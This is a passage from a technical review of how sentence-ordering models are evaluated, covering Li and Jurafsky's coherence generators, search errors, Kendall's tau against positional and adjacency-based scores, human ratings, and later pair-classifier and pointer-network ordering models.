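| Beam of 1, with look-ahead | 36% | 0.32 |
| Lapata's greedy search | 97% | 0.05 |

The model looks useless with greedy search but reaches a tau of 0.39 with exact search, where every remaining mistake comes from the model and not the search. Soricut and Marcu warn that a poor search can therefore hide which of two models is better.

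Look-ahead explains most of the difference between the bottom two rows. The program adds to each partial order's score an optimistic estimate of what the remaining sentences can contribute, assuming that each gets its best predecessor. In the bicycle story, A C scores 1.2 so far, and B can add up to 0.2 and D up to 1.4, for a total of 2.8. A B scores only 1.0, but C can add up to 1.5 and D up to 1.4, for a total of 3.9. A greedy search with this estimate would choose B at the first step and then restore the whole story.

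Soricut and Marcu argue that, since the originals are coherent, orders that score at least as high must be coherent too. This follows only if the model's score is a reliable measure of coherence, and a tau of 0.39 gives reason to doubt that. Soricut and Marcu also report failing to reproduce Barzilay and Lee's tau of 0.81 on the same earthquake reports, so that figure may depend on details of the original program.

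The count of search errors is a lower bound, because a search may return an order that scores above the original and still miss the best one, which only an exact search would reveal. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) applies the same count to speech recognition and makes the same point. It reports search errors in at most 1% of sentences and far more model errors, and concludes that the model was the main limitation.

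Better search does not guarantee better output either. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) presented an exact search for machine translation and found that ordinary beam search missed the model's highest-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. These errors often helped, because the highest-scoring translation was frequently empty. An ordering program cannot return an empty output, since it has to use every sentence, but if its scoring rule is bad, an exact search may still produce a worse order.

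Li and Jurafsky give no count of search errors, so it is unclear how much of their models' inaccuracy comes from a beam of only 10. They could have ruled out search errors for scores that depend only on neighbouring sentences. In *Computing Locally Coherent Discourses* (2004), Althaus, Karamanis and Koller proved that finding the best order is NP-complete, but they also adapted methods for the shortest-route problem. Their program found the best order of up to 50 sentences in under a second. When a score also depended on the sentence before the previous one, the commercial version took nearly two minutes for 20 units with random scores, so the method would be hard to apply to the latent-variable generator, which uses all the earlier text.

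There is little other evidence about beam width. *Context is Key* (2018) used beam search with a model that rates pairs of sentences, and found no difference between a beam of 100 and one of 128. This suggests that search errors were rare at that width, but it provides little evidence about a beam of 10.

### Results on Wikipedia paragraphs

Li and Jurafsky randomly picked 984 test paragraphs of at least 16 sentences from a 2014 copy of Wikipedia. They trained the generators on 30 million sentences that did not overlap with these paragraphs. For reconstruction they used only the mutual-information score, which had done best in the discrimination test.

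They also ran two older methods. For the entity grid, they treated two nouns as the same thing only if the words were identical, because software that matches pronouns to nouns was impractical on tens of millions of sentences. The other method averages the word vectors in each sentence, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings, and scores neighbouring sentences by how similar their averages are.

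| Model | Kendall's tau in reconstruction | Accuracy in the discrimination test |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable generator | 0.256 | 87.3% |
| Topic-based generator | 0.237 | 84.7% |
| Sequence-to-sequence generator | 0.226 | 84.0% |
| Entity grid | 0.143 | 68.6% |
| Word vectors | 0.084 | 59.7% |

Li and Jurafsky's table labels the reconstruction figures "Accuracy", but they are values of tau. In a paragraph of 16 sentences, the best generator's 0.256 corresponds to about 45 inverted pairs out of 120, not to a quarter of the sentences in the right place. Randomly ordering the sentences after the given first one would invert 52 or 53 pairs on average. Reconstruction was harder for this model than picking the original over a shuffled copy, which it did almost nine times out of ten.

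The word vectors did no better than guessing because similarity is the same in both directions. C resembles D exactly as much as D resembles C. Similarity can show that the mechanic's two sentences belong together, but not which comes first. Tau depends entirely on order, so the method scores close to zero.

All three generators score at least 0.08 higher than the entity grid, but the gaps between the generators are much smaller. If tau varies from paragraph to paragraph about as much as it does for random orders, an average over 984 paragraphs is uncertain by about 0.005. The topic-based generator's lead of 0.011 over the sequence-to-sequence model could then be partly due to chance, and Li and Jurafsky give no margins of error. The latent-variable generator's lead of 0.03 over the same model is more reliable.

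All the scores are low partly because the paragraphs are long. In *Context is Key*, a model that learned to tell the right next sentence from others in the same paragraph averaged a tau of 0.54 over the whole test set, but only 0.30 on paragraphs of ten sentences. A simple regression based on which words tend to occur early or late in a paragraph scored 0.40 on those. That study used paragraphs from a different collection, so the comparison is rough, but it makes 0.256 on 16 or more sentences less surprising.

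### Ordering sentences and writing them

If paragraph reconstruction tests how well a generator models coherence, then generators that restore order well should also write more coherent text. Li and Jurafsky's data allow a small check of this prediction. They gave each generator three consecutive sentences from a human text and had it write the next one. To get two or three new sentences, they added each generated sentence to the context and had the generator write another.

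They then trained a classifier on 128,000 examples to tell these continuations from the human ones, and tested it on 12,800 new examples. They called its error rate adversarial success. A perfect imitation of human text would score 0.5, since the classifier could only guess. The best generator scored 0.174, so the classifier was right 82.6% of the time.

| Generator and score | One new sentence | Two | Three |
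|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable, mutual information | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.054 |
| Topic-based, mutual information | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.043 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, mutual information | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, two-way | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.030 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, forward | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.024 |

For one new sentence, the three generators with mutual-information scores rank in the same order as in paragraph reconstruction. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. With two new sentences the order changes, and the topic-based generator ranks first. Its score of 0.154 is higher than its score for a single sentence, although Li and Jurafsky write that performance declines as texts get longer, so the figure may be a chance result or a misprint. They also report the best result for three sentences as 0.081 in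 the text but 0.054 in the table.

The three models are also closely related, since the topic-based and latent-variable generators both extend the sequence-to-sequence model. Better word prediction would probably raise both scores, even if ordering and writing had little else in common. Reconstruction, the harder test, also has no advantage here over discrimination, the easier one. The five systems in the table rank in the same order for one new sentence as they do in the discrimination test on Wikipedia. Li and Jurafsky give no reconstruction results for the two simpler scores, so it is unknown whether reconstruction would have ranked all five correctly.

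Adversarial success is a questionable measure of writing. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017), which Li co-wrote, tested the measure on chatbots. A chatbot that chose its words by random sampling reached 0.372, ten times the 0.037 of the same network with beam search. Yet one of the sampled replies was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects", and others were irrelevant to the question. The randomness made the replies hard to classify without making them good. Li and Jurafsky avoided this problem by using beam search for all their generators.

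The classifier's quality also matters, because a classifier that guesses would make any generator look human. To check for this, the chatbot researchers set up cases with known correct scores. For instance, a perfect classifier should score 0.5 when both sides of the comparison are human dialogues. A classifier with the hierarchical design Li and Jurafsky used, in which one network reads the sentences and another combines them, missed the correct scores by an average of 0.193. That is more than three times the gap between the best and worst of the three generators. The error may affect all generators alike and leave the ranking intact, but it is a reason not to give much weight to differences of 0.01.

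Shuffled sentences can also test an evaluation method. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes a measure called CHORD, which compares collections of texts by a large language model's internal representations of them. Shuffling more of the sentences made CHORD respond more strongly but hardly affected a comparison based on word counts, because shuffling leaves the counts unchanged. The same test on Li and Jurafsky's classifier would show whether it responds to how sentences connect or only to the wording of the generated sentences.

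### The protocol on new data in 2019

Xu and colleagues adopted the reconstruction test with a given first sentence, beam search and Kendall's tau. However, Li and Jurafsky had not released their code, and the only version of their data online consisted of numbers that were unusable without further details. Xu and colleagues therefore collected their own Wikipedia paragraphs of more than ten sentences, about twelve on average, and wrote their own versions of the earlier models, which they could not guarantee matched the originals.

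Their main claim was that Li and Jurafsky had given up on classifiers too early. A classifier that needs both neighbours of a sentence cannot guide a beam search, but one that rates two consecutive sentences can, because the last sentence placed is always available. Working with pairs also keeps the number of wrong examples manageable, since a paragraph of 12 sentences has 479 million possible orders but only 132 ordered pairs of different sentences.

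The model turns each sentence in a pair into a vector. A small network then scores the pair from both vectors, their difference, the size of that difference and their product. In training, the network scores a sentence paired with its true successor and with another sentence from the same text, and it is penalized unless the true successor scores at least 5 points higher. Using a wrong sentence from the same text prevents the network from relying on differences in subject or style. A second network scores the pair in reverse, and the model averages the two scores. Accuracy hardly improved once training covered about 20% of the possible wrong pairs.

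Xu and colleagues ran two tests. The easier one used only paragraphs from articles about people, divided at random into training and test sets. In the harder one, they still trained on people but tested on 414 paragraphs about stars, planets and other celestial bodies. One version of the classifier used sentence vectors from a language model trained on the same articles, and the other used vectors from InferSent, an encoder that other researchers had trained on a much larger labelled collection. They also tested the language model on its own, scoring each sentence by how much the whole preceding text raised its probability.

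| Model | People: discrimination | People: tau | Celestial bodies: discrimination | Celestial bodies: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair classifier, language-model vectors | 96.0% | 0.290 | 81.3% | 0.233 |
| Pair classifier, InferSent vectors | 94.0% | 0.274 | 80.4% | 0.251 |
| Language model | 93.8% | 0.142 | 74.8% | 0.166 |
| Sequence-to-sequence generator | 86.6% | 0.212 | 69.4% | 0.210 |

Both pair classifiers beat both generators in reconstruction, on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. The score of 0.290 is not directly comparable with Li and Jurafsky's 0.256, because shorter paragraphs are easier to restore, and random guessing alone scores about 0.17 on paragraphs of twelve sentences.

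The language model picked the original over a shuffled copy in 93.8% of the pairs about people, well ahead of the sequence-to-sequence generator. In reconstruction it fell far behind that generator, with a tau of 0.142, which is no better than guessing. The two tests therefore rank the same models differently here, which they did not do in Li and Jurafsky's experiment. One possible explanation is that the language model uses all the preceding text. In the discrimination test, the original article provides a sound context throughout, but in reconstruction an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later choice. The sequence-to-sequence generator uses only neighbouring sentences, so an early mistake does less damage.

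The comparison may be unfair to the generators, because the articles about people contain only about 656,000 sentences in total, roughly 2% of the 30 million on which Li and Jurafsky trained their generators. A generator must learn to predict every word, so it probably needs more text than a classifier that only has to recognise a plausible pair. The results show that a classifier can work well with beam search and little data, but not which approach would do better with 30 million sentences.

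Xu and colleagues also tested their coherence scores without shuffling, by comparing them with Wikipedia editors' flags on articles that need a rewrite. Editors sometimes flag articles for reasons other than coherence. Among articles of 2,000 to 6,000 characters, the flagged ones had an average score of 0.56 and the others 0.79, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Among articles of 8,000 to 14,000 characters, the averages were 0.60 and 0.64, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). Xu and colleagues suggest that a long article may be incoherent in only one part, which averaging over all the paragraphs would hide.

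## What position scoring penalises and what Kendall's tau misses, 2017-2020

Li and Jurafsky defend their choice of Kendall's tau in a single sentence, writing that scoring the absolute positions of sentences would be "too harsh" because it would penalise orders that keep the relative positions through which local coherence shows. They offer no measurements, but the argument is easy to check by counting. It justifies tau only if positional accuracy penalises such orders and tau does not.

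### Six ways to disorder ten sentences

Lapata's 2006 article gives an example in which two imaginary systems put a ten-sentence text, A to J, in the wrong order. The table adds four other wrong orders. Its last column, the neighbour rate, gives the share of originally adjacent sentence pairs that stay together.

| Order | Positional accuracy | Kendall's tau | Neighbour rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A D E C F G I H J (Lapata's System 1) | 0.3 | 0.82 | 2/9 |
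| J B C D E F G H I A (Lapata's System 2) | 0.8 | 0.24 | 7/9 |
| B C D E F G H I J A (first sentence moved to the end) | 0 | 0.60 | 8/9 |
| F G H I J A B C D E (halves exchanged) | 0 | −0.11 | 8/9 |
| B A D C F E H G J I (each pair of neighbours swapped) | 0 | 0.78 | 0/9 |
| A C D E F G H I J B (second sentence moved to the end) | 0.1 | 0.64 | 7/9 |

Moving A to the end supports Li and Jurafsky, as the same mistake did in the bicycle story. When one sentence moves d places, each of the d sentences it passes shifts by one place, so d + 1 sentences end up in the wrong position. Tau counts only d pairs as out of order, each made up of the moved sentence and one it passed. Moving the first sentence of an n-sentence text to the end gives a positional accuracy of 0 at any length, but a tau of 1 − 4/n, which is 0.60 for ten sentences and 0.75 for sixteen.

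That mistake cannot occur in Li and Jurafsky's test, because the tester supplies the first sentence. The closest possible mistake is to move the second sentence to the end. Only A then keeps its position, so positional accuracy is 0.1, while tau is 0.64. In a paragraph of 16 sentences, the same mistake gives a positional accuracy of 0.06 and a tau of 0.77. The argument therefore also holds when the first sentence is fixed.

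Positional accuracy is sometimes more lenient than tau. Lapata's System 2 swaps the first and last sentences and leaves the other eight in place, for a positional accuracy of 0.8. The swap reverses 17 of the 45 pairs, giving the tau of 0.24 that Lapata defended. System 1 makes only four inversions, all between sentences that are close together, and has a tau of 0.82. But it keeps just two of the nine original joins, D to E and F to G. System 2 therefore scores far higher than System 1 on positional accuracy and on original joins kept, despite its much lower tau.

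Tau and the number of broken joins disagree most on the exchanged halves and the swapped neighbours. Exchanging the halves breaks only the join between E and F, yet tau falls to −0.11, slightly below the average for a random shuffle. Swapping each pair of neighbours breaks every join, yet tau is 0.78. The bicycle story would then begin "She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street. Mara's bicycle had a flat tyre. He patched the hole in ten minutes." Tau is even higher for this mistake in longer texts, reaching 0.87 for 16 sentences.

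Lapata recommended tau partly because she thought it sensitive to items that always appear next to each other, even if their absolute positions differ. Tau is only weakly sensitive to this. A block that moves as a unit keeps its internal pairs in order, which raises tau, but having A somewhere before J raises it just as much as having A directly before B.

*Semantic-Guided Reading Order Reconstruction in Historical Armenian Newspapers with LLMs*, a 2026 paper on putting the text blocks of a newspaper page in order, measures the share of inverted pairs. A page often carries several independent articles that can be read in any order, yet the measure counts swapping two whole articles as heavily as scrambling the text within one. The paper therefore treats its scores as an upper limit on the true errors. The halves of a paragraph are rarely so independent. If sentences A to E describe a woman's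 childhood and F to J her career, a reader will notice when the halves are swapped, so tau should fall, though perhaps not to the level of a random shuffle.

Li and Jurafsky's argument therefore holds only in part. Tau is better than positional accuracy when one sentence has moved and the others have shifted to fill the gap. But their stated reason for using tau was local coherence, which depends on nearby sentences, and tau measures overall order. The neighbour rate would have been a better measure of local coherence.

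A measure that counts correct adjacent pairs would also have suited Li and Jurafsky's models, which score a sentence mainly by how well it goes with its neighbour. If such a model restores ten sentences, A to J, as A F G H I J B C D E, seven of the nine adjacent pairs are correct, but tau is only 0.11. The total coherence score differs from that of the original order only through the other two pairs. Some of the low taus of 2017 may come from long correct stretches in the wrong place, but Li and Jurafsky report no measure that would show this.

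### The credit for a given first sentence

Supplying the first sentence raises the average tau of a blind guess from 0 to 2/n. Of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a paragraph, the n − 1 that include the first sentence are always in order. A blind guess inverts half of the others on average, which is (n − 1)(n − 2)/4 inversions, so the average tau is

τ = 1 − 2 × [(n − 1)(n − 2)/4] / [n(n − 1)/2] = 1 − (n − 2)/n = 2/n

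When a program is given the first sentence, ordering the rest at random yields an average tau of 0.4 for five sentences, 0.2 for ten and 0.125 for sixteen. A tau of 0.4 on five-sentence stories is therefore no better than chance if the program received the first sentence, but well above the chance average of 0 if it did not. With ten sentences whose correct order is A to J, the ordering A F G H I J B C D E scores below the 0.2 average even though seven of its nine adjacent pairs are correct.

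Calculating tau for the remaining sentences alone, as (nτ − 2)/(n − 2), removes this credit, so a random guess averages 0. Li and Jurafsky say only that their paragraphs had at least 16 sentences, so the table gives adjusted scores for two possible lengths.

| Model | Reported tau | Adjusted, 16 sentences | Adjusted, 24 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-variable generator | 0.256 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
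| Topic-based generator | 0.237 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Sequence-to-sequence generator | 0.226 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Entity grid | 0.143 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Word vectors | 0.084 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The best generator's reported score is less than twice the entity grid's, but its adjusted score is about three times as high for 24 sentences and about seven times as high for 16. The reported scores therefore understate the generators' lead over the entity grid, and they make all five models look better than they were. About one in five random orderings of a 16-sentence paragraph has a tau of at least 0.256, but guessing could not produce an average that high over 984 paragraphs.

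These adjustments assume that Li and Jurafsky counted the first sentence when they calculated tau. Their formula suggests they did, because it defines N as the number of sentences in the original document, but the results in the 2016 version of their article raise some doubt. There they also tested a generator without giving it the first sentence. The program started with the pair of sentences that had the highest coherence score, then extended the chain to the left or right, whichever scored better. Tau was 0.175 without the first sentence and 0.216 with it, an improvement Li and Jurafsky considered expected.

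The improvement is smaller than the free credit for the first sentence should produce on its own. If the generator had ordered the remaining sentences with a tau of 0.175, the overall tau would have been 0.28 for a 16-sentence paragraph and 0.24 for a 24-sentence one. The left-to-right beam search may have worked less well than growing a chain from its most certain link. Or the program may have left the first sentence out of the count, so that the chance score is 0 and the reported scores need no adjustment.

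### The formula in the appendix

Both versions of the article print the formula for tau with the denominator N(N − 1), which is twice the number of sentence pairs. With this denominator, tau runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of pairs in the right order.

Researchers also report this share under other names. In machine translation it is called pairwise accuracy, and *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. Prabhumoye and colleagues report it for restored texts as Rouge-S, alongside tau. Rouge-S adds no information to tau, since a tau of 0.60, for example, always corresponds to a Rouge-S of 80%.

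On the printed scale, even the best generator would have done far worse than random guessing. If the count included the first sentence, the word vectors' score of 0.084 would be impossible for a 16-sentence paragraph. The first sentence keeps 15 of the 120 pairs in order, so the lowest possible value is 0.125. An average of 0.084 would require paragraphs of about 24 sentences, with all the sentences after the first in exact reverse order every time.

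Li and Jurafsky do not comment on the formula, so we can only infer that they calculated the standard tau. Xu and colleagues' results support this inference. They used a separate program for the same kind of test, and their sequence-to-sequence generator scored 0.21, close to the 0.226 from 2017. The mistake in the printed formula may have come from a program that checks each pair of sentences in both directions and so counts every inversion twice. The printed formula gives the standard tau if inversions are counted that way.

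### Scores for neighbours and unbroken runs

Summarisation researchers had noticed more than a decade earlier that tau does not measure adjacency. In 2004, Okazaki, Matsuo and Ishizuka proposed a score close to the neighbour rate, called sentence continuity, in *Improving Chronological Sentence Ordering by Precedence Relation*. Sentence continuity is the share of sentences that come directly after the right predecessor, counting the opening sentence as correct if it also opens the reference text.

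Okazaki and colleagues used summaries made of sentences from Japanese newspaper articles. Judges graded the order of each summary and, if it was poor, moved sentences until it was acceptable. Okazaki and colleagues compared the original order with the corrected one. In their nine-sentence example, the judge's reading is interrupted at four points, so continuity is 5/9, or 0.56, while tau is 0.72.

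The judges found 36% of the summaries acceptable or perfect when a program had sorted the sentences by date, 55% when it used Okazaki and colleagues' improved method, and 74% when a person had ordered them. Continuity differed significantly between sorting by date and each of the other two, but tau and Spearman's coefficient did not. When Okazaki and colleagues instead compared the summaries with a single human order prepared in advance, none of the three scores separated these methods. Paragraph reconstruction always uses a single order prepared in advance, so continuity may not keep its advantage there.

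Bollegala, Okazaki and Ishizuka (2005), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Sentence Ordering for Multidocument Summarization*, argued that readers are likely to mind an inversion more when the two sentences are close together. They proposed a weighted tau in which the weight of an inversion falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional place separating the sentences. As printed, their formula gives no weight to an inversion of direct neighbours and can fall far below −1. It works as they describe if neighbours get a weight of 1 and the divisor is the total weight of all pairs.

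They also proposed average continuity, which extends the neighbour rate to runs of two, three and four sentences and combines the three shares in a geometric mean. Bollegala's master's thesis, *Improving Coherence in Multi-Document Summarization Through Proper Ordering of Sentences*, compared it with the grades judges gave 90 summaries. He divided the range of each score into four equal bands, one for each grade from unacceptable to perfect. Average continuity matched the judges' grade for 57 summaries, tau for 51 and Spearman's coefficient for 43.

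Of the two best scores, average continuity was more reliable in its top band and Kendall's tau in its bottom band. The judges rated all 14 summaries in average continuity's top band as perfect, compared with 17 of the 32 in tau's. They agreed with 13 of tau's 16 bottom-band placements, but with only 36 of average continuity's 61. Bollegala acknowledges that the choice of equal bands was arbitrary, and different bands might have changed the totals.

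The longest common subsequence is the longest list of sentences that appear in the same relative order in both texts. Like tau, this measure does not require the sentences to be next to each other. Prabhumoye and colleagues report the subsequence's length as a share of the text. An editor could restore the original by moving only the remaining sentences. A weighted version gives extra credit to unbroken runs, for example by squaring the length of each run, adding the squares and taking the square root of the total.

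| Order | Kendall's tau | Distance-weighted tau | Longest common subsequence | With runs squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapata's System 1 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Lapata's System 2 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| First sentence moved to the end | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Halves exchanged | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Each pair of neighbours swapped | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Second sentence moved to the end | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

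The plain subsequence score is the same for exchanged halves and swapped neighbours, because each leaves five sentences in order. Both weighted scores rate the exchanged halves much higher, while tau rates the swapped neighbours higher. The scores alone cannot show which ranking is closer to a reader's experience.

### Ratings of reordered abstracts

In *Evaluating Text Coherence at Sentence and Paragraph Levels*, Liu, Zeng and Li (2020) compared three scores with readers' ratings. Two ordering models, neural networks trained to predict the original order of shuffled sentences, each restored 40 shuffled abstracts of scientific papers, producing 80 texts. Six judges, three for each half of the texts, rated coherence from 1 (nonsense) to 5 (as fluent as a human text).

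The judges agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Liu and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted a text's average rating.

| Score | Variation in ratings explained | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 57% | 0.76 |
| Positional accuracy | 62% | 0.79 |
| Weighted longest common subsequence | 67% | 0.82 |

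Their weighted subsequence score rewards unbroken runs of consecutive sentences. They chose it partly because judges found such a run easy to follow even when it was misplaced. They describe its correlation with the ratings as significantly higher than tau's, but report no test of the difference. With 80 texts, drawn from only 40 abstracts, the correlation for tau alone is uncertain by about ±0.1.

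The comparison also mixes the effect of unbroken runs with the effect of length. Liu and colleagues included a length correction that lowers their score as a text gets longer, reasoning that readers get lost more easily in long texts. If the judges gave longer abstracts lower ratings, the score would have predicted the ratings better than tau even if unbroken runs made no difference. Testing a version without the correction would have shown how much of the advantage came from the runs.

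Positional accuracy also did better than tau, which counts against the view that it is too harsh. The abstracts averaged only about seven sentences, and swapping two neighbouring sentences in a text of seven lowers positional accuracy by 0.29 but tau by only 0.10. Readers' judgments may be closer to positional accuracy here. Lapata's raters likewise gave nearly perfect orders significantly higher marks than all others.

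Tau itself predicted ratings much better than in Lapata's experiment, where it explained about a fifth of the variation. Unlike Lapata, Liu and colleagues do not mention removing pronouns or connectives. A misplaced "this" or "therefore" probably made bad orders easier to notice. The texts also differed in subject and length, so this difference in editing may not be the only cause.

Researchers mostly use these scores to decide which of two models is better, but the weighted subsequence score ranked two ordering models differently from the judges. SE-Graph scored 0.625 on the full set of test abstracts and ATTOrderNet scored 0.612, yet the judges slightly preferred ATTOrderNet's versions. Tau also favoured SE-Graph, and only positional accuracy favoured ATTOrderNet. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to reading order, because four of the six judges rated SE-Graph's versions first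 and were already familiar with the abstracts when they reached ATTOrderNet's. That is plausible, but a gap of 0.013 may also be too small for readers to notice.

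## Models trained to output the order, 2016-2023

SE-Graph and ATTOrderNet, the models whose restored abstracts Liu and colleagues showed to judges, were trained to order sentences on thousands of shuffled texts with known answers. Before the test, Li and Jurafsky's generators had been trained only to predict sentences, not to order them. The shift to training models on ordering began in July 2016, a month after Li and Jurafsky's article first appeared online, when *Neural Sentence Ordering* (Chen, Qiu and Huang, 2016) proposed studying sentence ordering as a task of its own. Most earlier researchers had treated it as one step in a larger task, such as summarising several news articles.

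Training data for the task is easy to produce, because a program can shuffle any paragraph and keep the original order as the answer. Chen and colleagues collected about 1.1 million abstracts of scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv and set aside a tenth for testing.

### Judging two sentences at a time

Their model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that one comes before the other, whether or not they are neighbours. It learns from pairs in the right order and the same pairs reversed. The score of a whole order o is the sum over all its pairs:

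score(o) = Σ log p(oᵢ comes before oⱼ), for all i < j

For four sentences A B C D, the score adds six terms, one for each pair, whereas Li and Jurafsky's score covers only the three pairs of neighbours. A beam search with a beam of 128 then looks for the best order. It starts from every sentence in turn, so the program has to find the opening sentence itself.

The model restored 33.4% of the test abstracts exactly. Random orders were correct for as many as 8.1% because many abstracts are very short. The model got 92.7% of two-sentence abstracts right, but only 0.15% of those with ten sentences. *Context is Key* reports 32.2% for an independent version of the model on the same data.

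Whether to add up all pairs or only neighbours depends on the score one wants to improve. Manku and Paul (2021), in *Local and Global Context-Based Pairwise Models for Sentence Ordering*, ran beam search both ways with the same pair classifiers. On one set of five-sentence stories, counting only neighbours gave more perfect matches (22.0% against 20.3%), while counting all pairs gave a higher tau (0.602 against 0.590). They explain that one wrong prediction can spoil a perfect match, and that ordering five sentences depends on four predictions when only neighbours count but on ten when all pairs do. The extra predictions help tau, which is itself calculated from pairs.

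A pair classifier's main weakness is that it doesn't use the rest of the paragraph. In the bicycle story, "He patched the hole in ten minutes" (D) and "She wheeled it to the shop on Elm Street" (B) make sense in either order on their own. Only C, which mentions the mechanic, shows that the patching happened at the shop. Manku and Paul later gave their classifier a summary of the whole paragraph along with each pair. On one collection of stories, its accuracy on pairs rose from 90.1% to 92.8%, and the share of perfectly restored stories rose from 51% to 61%.

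### Pointing to the next sentence

Two other groups proposed a different remedy in late 2016. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Neural Sentence Ordering Using Pointer Network*, used a network that reads all the sentences and then picks them one at a time. At each step it gives every sentence a probability of coming next, which depends on the sentences already placed and on the whole set S:

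P(o) = P(o₁ | S) × P(o₂ | o₁, S) × P(o₃ | o₁, o₂, S) × ...

This pointer network restored the exact sentence order of 40.4% of the arXiv abstracts with a beam of 64, and 40.0% with greedy search. The small difference suggests that search errors had little effect on its accuracy.

Gong and colleagues' network reads the shuffled sentences in sequence, so their input order can affect the result. Logeswaran, Lee and Radev (2016), in *Sentence Ordering Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided this with an encoder that produces the same summary whatever order the sentences are in. The encoder processes all the sentences ten times, weighting some more than others. Without it, their model's tau on abstracts from the machine learning conference NeurIPS fell from 0.72 to 0.50.

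Logeswaran and colleagues also reran a forward-only generator like Li and Jurafsky's simplest one, trained on the same abstracts and also not given the first sentence. Its tau was 0.27 on the NeurIPS abstracts. On longer abstracts of research grants, its tau was 0.10 and the pointer model's was 0.51. Logeswaran and colleagues point out that Li and Jurafsky's generators had far more training text, which may have helped.

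### The texts

Logeswaran and colleagues chose abstracts because they usually follow a pattern, from background to method to results. With arbitrary text, they argue, a low score could mean either a poor model or a paragraph with several plausible orders. Later researchers mostly used the same few collections:

| Collection | Texts | Average sentences | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | about 1.1 million | 5.4 | 35 |
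| NeurIPS abstracts | 3,259 | 6 | 15 |
| AAN abstracts (computational linguistics) | 12,157 | 5 | 20 |
| NSF abstracts (US research grants) | about 128,000 | 8.9 | 40 |
| SIND photo stories | 50,200 | 5 | 5 |
| ROC stories | 98,162 | 5 | 5 |
| Film plots from Wikipedia | about 35,000 | 13.5 | 20 |

The ROC stories are short accounts of everyday events, written by people and full of cause and effect. The photo stories are captions that people wrote for a series of five pictures. They are harder to order because some of the information is in the pictures, which the model does not see. The film plots were cut off after 20 sentences for the experiments.

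### Sorting by constraints

The decoder of a pointer network can return the wrong number of sentences. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that ATTOrderNet did so for 5.9% of the NSF abstracts, and for 11.6% of those with more than ten sentences. They returned to comparing pairs of sentences, but replaced the beam search with topological sorting, a standard method. A classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google had trained partly to recognize whether one passage follows another, predicts which sentence of each pair comes first. Each prediction becomes an arrow from the earlier sentence to the later one, and the sort lists the sentences so that all the arrows point forwards.

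This works only if the decisions are consistent. Suppose the classifier puts A first, B before C and C before D, but D before B. The last three decisions form a cycle, so any order contradicts at least one of them. The sort ignores how confident the classifier was about each decision. If the probabilities were 0.9 for B before C, 0.8 for C before D and only 0.55 for D before B, choosing the order with the highest sum of log probabilities over all pairs, as Chen and colleagues did, would give A B C D, which contradicts only the least confident decision.

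The sorting method of Prabhumoye and colleagues had a tau of 0.81 on the NeurIPS abstracts. ATTOrderNet scored 0.67, or 0.73 when they added BERT to it. They write that their method also beat ATTOrderNet on every score for the NSF abstracts, but their table shows it behind on perfect matches (10.4% against 13.2%) and on positional accuracy. The method's NSF tau of 0.66 is also doubtful, because they report that 69.6% of sentence pairs were in the right order, which corresponds to a tau of 0.39.

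Prabhumoye and colleagues also asked people to compare the restored orders. They used photo stories because scientific abstracts would have required expert readers. Ten judges each saw ten pairs of texts for each of three comparisons, so each row below is based on 100 judgements. For each pair, the judges picked the text they thought was in the right order or stated no preference.

| Comparison | Chose the first | No preference | Chose the second |
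|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting method or ATTOrderNet with BERT | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Sorting method or author's order | 26% | 20% | 54% |
| ATTOrderNet with BERT or author's order | 24% | 22% | 54% |

The judges preferred the sorting method to ATTOrderNet by 41 to 31, which is weak evidence of a real preference. If readers had none, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time. The systems' taus on these stories were 0.60 and 0.52, and 100 judgements were too few to confirm such a small difference. The preference for the author's order is reliable, but the judges did not choose it in 46 of 100 comparisons with the sorting method.

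One story in the appendix suggests why. A family sits down to a reunion dinner, and the next four sentences cover the food, Gemma's love of the decorations, Aunt Harriot's trouble choosing a wine and Bob's jokes. Both methods put these four sentences in a different order that still reads well. The sorting method swapped Gemma and Aunt Harriot, for a tau of 0.8. ATTOrderNet's order was wine, jokes, decorations, food, for a tau of 0.

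Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Sentence Ordering Based on Constraint Graphs*, kept the pair decisions but replaced the sort with a trained network. They trained separate classifiers, each for pairs within a certain distance, because different clues work at different distances. A pronoun may show that one sentence directly follows another, while "finally" shows only that a sentence comes late. Each classifier's decisions form a graph. A neural network combines the graphs with the content of the sentences and scores each sentence, and the scores determine the order.

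This raised tau by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the sorting method on four of five collections, but by 0.13 on the NSF abstracts. Zhu and colleagues also found that the published code for the sorting method had not shuffled the test texts, which inflated its results. When the method's decisions form a circle, the sort has to start somewhere, and starting from the original order probably helped. Once they shuffled the texts, the sorting method's tau fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on the photo stories and from 0.66 to 0.48 on the NSF abstracts.

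### Writing the order as a list of markers

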